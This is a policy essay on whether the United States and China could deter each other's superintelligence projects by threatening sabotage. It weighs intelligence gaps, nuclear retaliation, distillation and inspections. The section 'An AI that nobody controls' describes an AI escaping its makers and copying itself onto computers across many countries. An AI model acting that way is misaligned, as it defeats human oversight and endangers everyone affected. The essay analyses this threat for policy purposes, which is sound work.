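A state can sabotage the right project at the right time only if it knows what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks American and Chinese intelligence would often get this wrong. Agencies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much, and satellites can't see it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a strong model built far more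 cheaply than American ones. Progress may also come in bursts, in many laboratories at once. Spies watching for danger can also steal secrets, so the rival has good reason to shut them out.

Even fairly good intelligence agencies could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of being on the verge of superintelligence in a given year, and the agencies would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of such cases but also in 10 per cent of ordinary years. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would then be correct. American analysts picked the wrong Chinese plant before 1964, even though a plant is much easier to see than a rival's progress towards superintelligence.

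Each side would also know that the other might attack on a false alarm, which would give both a reason to strike first. Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, helped write an early critique of MAIM that foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He added in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack regardless of its announced doctrine. But a public doctrine of sabotage adds to the fear, as McMaster's talk of preventive war did in Korea.

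The United States and China could end up sabotaging each other even though neither wants to. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a model of this problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. In the model, the two countries would grow fastest if they both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whether or not the other cooperates, so both choose sabotage.

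Governments that expect to deal with each other for years can escape this trap, because a saboteur gives up the future gains from cooperation. Suppose each state's payoff per round is 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both sabotage, and 4 if it sabotages a cooperating rival. If one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, cooperating is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1), or one in three. Cooperation is harder to sustain if a government believes that catching its rival off guard could give it a decisive strategic advantage. If it values that outcome at 10 instead of 4, the chance of another round must be at least 78 per cent.

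### Delaney's three estimates

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks MAIM into three claims and gives a numerical estimate for each. It assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. Each estimate also assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Estimate | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it |
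|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China would fear retaliation, or hope to catch up quickly |
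| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | About 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington might think China was bluffing, or carry on in protected data centres |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17 per cent of cases, China does serious damage but the United States doesn't back down. Some of those cases would end with Americans rebuilding, and others could end in war.

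These are one researcher's judgements, and the three claims affect one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. The figures also leave out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the United States expects an attack and so never races.

### Would nuclear retaliation still work?

Toleration depends on whether a state could still punish a rival that had superintelligence. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that it could, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States. Before 1945 a determined great power could have conquered such a state unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear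 weapons now make it very dangerous to invade, and America's much larger arsenal has not persuaded Kim to disarm.

Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the weaker side can hold out if it is willing to accept more risk. If the United States or China lost the AI race, it would be the weaker side, as Kim is now, but with many more warheads than he has.

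To escape this, the winner would have to destroy the loser's nuclear weapons before they were launched, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks superintelligence would struggle to do either. To disarm the loser, the winner would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at about the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A defence would have to cope with decoys, missiles that change course at random, and bombs already smuggled into cities.

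A simple calculation supports Fearon. Suppose an attacker must destroy 600 warheads, roughly what China had at the start of 2025. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would still miss six on average. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent per warhead. This assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. AI is most worrying where that assumption is false, because one break-in to a command system might disable hundreds of missiles at once. Fearon proposes cutting command systems off from outside networks and relying on codes printed on paper. That should work if governments do it in time, but they might not if AI packed decades of weapons research into a year.

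Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. They cite a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent systems would locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They doubt this would be easy but worry about how governments would prepare for it. A government that feared losing its arsenal might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Kim's 2022 law already provides for automatic retaliation, for much the same reason. A rival's AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never disarmed anyone.

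Nuclear weapons would also protect only what their owner would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib think a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory but could no longer project force around the world. It could hardly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea, for example. Kim's missiles have already raised doubts in South Korea and Japan about whether a president would risk an American city to protect them. Both countries would then also have to ask whether American forces could still win a conventional war on their behalf.

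Threats of nuclear retaliation are weaker still against a rival that gains power without attacking. If China used superintelligence to outgrow every other economy, or to sway foreign voters, no president could credibly answer with nuclear weapons. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. If he is wrong, his argument about submarines and missiles would not offer much reassurance.

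### Living with a rival's lead

Rice wanted stronger defences and calmer language as well as deterrence. Mazarr proposes a similar mix for AI, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would watch each other closely. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and would protect its data centres, power supplies and other vital systems so that no single attack could be decisive. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so he expects nobody to get a sudden chance to dominate.

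Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy, inspired by the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead in the AI race, rather than to win the race or slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly puts resilience at the centre of a competitive strategy.

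These proposals conflict with MAIM over data centres, which RAND's strategists want to protect and Hendrycks and his colleagues want to leave exposed to attack. The Cold War is only a partial guide. When the superpowers hid their missiles in submarines, each made itself safer without gaining the ability to disarm the other. Fortifying a data centre would remove a rival's temptation to attack it, but might also protect the project that the rival fears most. Fortification would therefore reassure the rival only if it trusted its own nuclear deterrent to survive whatever AI the project produced.

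In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They also found that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

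The later version considers four factors, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. A state that already had AGI might expect an attack to work better and to lose less by it, which would help explain the finding about monopolies. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, which Truman refused to defend by preventive war.

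The finding complicates the case for toleration, because a government that lets its rival finish first may face a rival with a strong motive to attack. Mazarr's promises of restraint would matter most coming from the leading state, but that state would also be the hardest to believe. As Delaney notes, little it said beforehand could bind it once nobody could resist it.

### Possession, use and the missing test

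Except for Fearon, these writers mainly compare AI with the Soviet–American standoff or with Iran. Applying the arguments about Korea to AI requires inference, and several of those arguments depend on features that AI lacks.

Rice proposed to tolerate the possession of nuclear weapons and punish their use. This distinction is workable because a stored warhead harms nobody and the whole world would notice if it exploded over a city. The distinction is harder to apply to superintelligence, which is useful only while it is running. The same system might design medicines and look for weaknesses in another country's defences on the same day. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading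 states and companies agree to make military systems recognisably different, for example with special hardware.

A red line for the use of AI would therefore have to be defined by effects, such as a disabled nuclear command system or a national blackout. These effects would be obvious, but it might not be clear who caused them. Rice's threat over secret nuclear sales has the same weakness. Her approach could cover the worst attacks by a rival's AI, but not a slow gain in power that breaks no rule.

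Seismographs around the world detected North Korea's first nuclear test, but nothing as obvious as an explosion would mark the shift to fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja would forbid such research, which they distinguish from the help that AI systems already give researchers in developing new systems.

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge their rivals' progress. She thinks a faster, more open race could therefore be safer.

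However, a faster race would leave less time for sabotage. If a recursion took six months to produce superintelligence and spies needed three months to confirm that it had started, a government would have only three months to warn, negotiate and escalate from cyberattacks to stronger measures.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see, and North Korea's programme was also easiest to stop early, when it depended on one known site. But an early line is harder to defend politically, because it would forbid much harmless and profitable work to prevent something that may be years away.

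### An AI that nobody controls

Threats work on Kim because he wants to stay alive and in power, and because the Americans know roughly what he values. An AI that had escaped its makers would have no capital city to bomb. It might have copied itself onto computers in many countries, including the one trying to deter it, and perhaps nobody would know what it wanted. Destroying the country that built it would kill millions of people without stopping it.

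An advance threat could encourage a government to be careful, but every government already has good reason to fear losing control of its AI. It is more likely to make a mistake because it misjudges the risk or feels rushed. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the RAND collection that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. Threats of sabotage might slow a government down or push it to finish before it is sabotaged.

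Rice's position therefore offers little protection against this danger, and the case for prevention is strongest here. The case holds even if the rival is neither malicious nor irrational, since a well-meaning government could make the same mistake. But it applies equally to a country's own laboratories, whereas McMaster had no reason to fear that American warheads would start acting on their own. If the United States wrecked Chinese projects while its own companies pressed ahead, it would remove only part of the risk and might increase the rest. Delaney expects that if China were alarmed enough to attack, it would also be willing to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

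### How easily the technology spreads

Kim has held back from selling bomb material partly because he had little of it and needed it himself. A company with an AI model doesn't face that limit, because it can copy the model and keep the original. A trained model is a file, which a thief can carry out of a building or send abroad in hours. Rivals can also learn from a stronger model without stealing it, by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation.

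American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training new models on their answers. Distillation is a standard technique that developers also use on their own models, so the dispute is about whose models a company may distill.

Copying the leader's models makes a monopoly less likely, which weakens the case for prevention. Wildeford, who criticizes MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney have pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. A follower that can keep copying has less reason to resort to bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI improves AI, could turn a small lead into a huge one. This might be especially likely if the leader stopped selling access to its best models, because a rival has to query a model to distil it.

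The same ease of copying makes the technology harder to contain. Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons than about one great power conquering another. Threats of retaliation do little against people who have no territory to lose. Rice's red line on transfers would not help either, because if the technology were stolen from a country's companies, their government could truthfully say it had transferred nothing. Advanced chips are the main exception, because a stolen model still needs computers to run on. The largest data centres are expensive, slow to build and visible from space, like the reactors that revealed earlier nuclear programmes.

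### A rival of equal strength

In 2017 the United States could imagine a war that ended North Korea's programme by occupying the country. It cannot occupy China, which has hundreds of nuclear warheads and the world's second-largest economy. In the calculation used for Korea, this raises the number of people an attack would kill and lowers the chance that it would end the threat. Superintelligence may also raise the number who would die if toleration failed, perhaps to everyone, and the calculation could then justify almost any attack that reduced the danger. An attack would reduce it very little if both countries started again in secret, having learned from the first attempt and with more reason to hurry.

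American companies lead in AI, so the United States may be the country others want to stop. It would then be asking China and Russia to tolerate an American superintelligence and rely on their own nuclear weapons for protection. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor steal the leading models. Americans who agree with McMaster that nobody should risk a city on Kim's judgement should expect Chinese and Russian officials to say the same about an American president.

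Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran is therefore awkward. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the attackers still lost track of its uranium. In an attack on AI, the data centres would correspond to Iran's enrichment plants and the trained models to its uranium, but a model is much easier to hide and can be copied.

The end of inspections in Iran is a more serious warning for MAIM, whose supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. The threat alone might bring inspectors in, as sanctions helped to do in Iran before the 2015 deal, but the first attack could leave the saboteur knowing less about its rival than before.

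If the United States and China have comparable AI, they could accept the same limit on automated research, and either could resume if the other cheated. Washington never had this option with Kim, whom it asked to give up the weapons that protected him while it kept its own. Brundage suggests that inspectors could account for what each side's most advanced chips are doing, so that little computing power is left unexplained. Each government would have to admit foreign inspectors to buildings that hold some of its most valuable commercial and military secrets.
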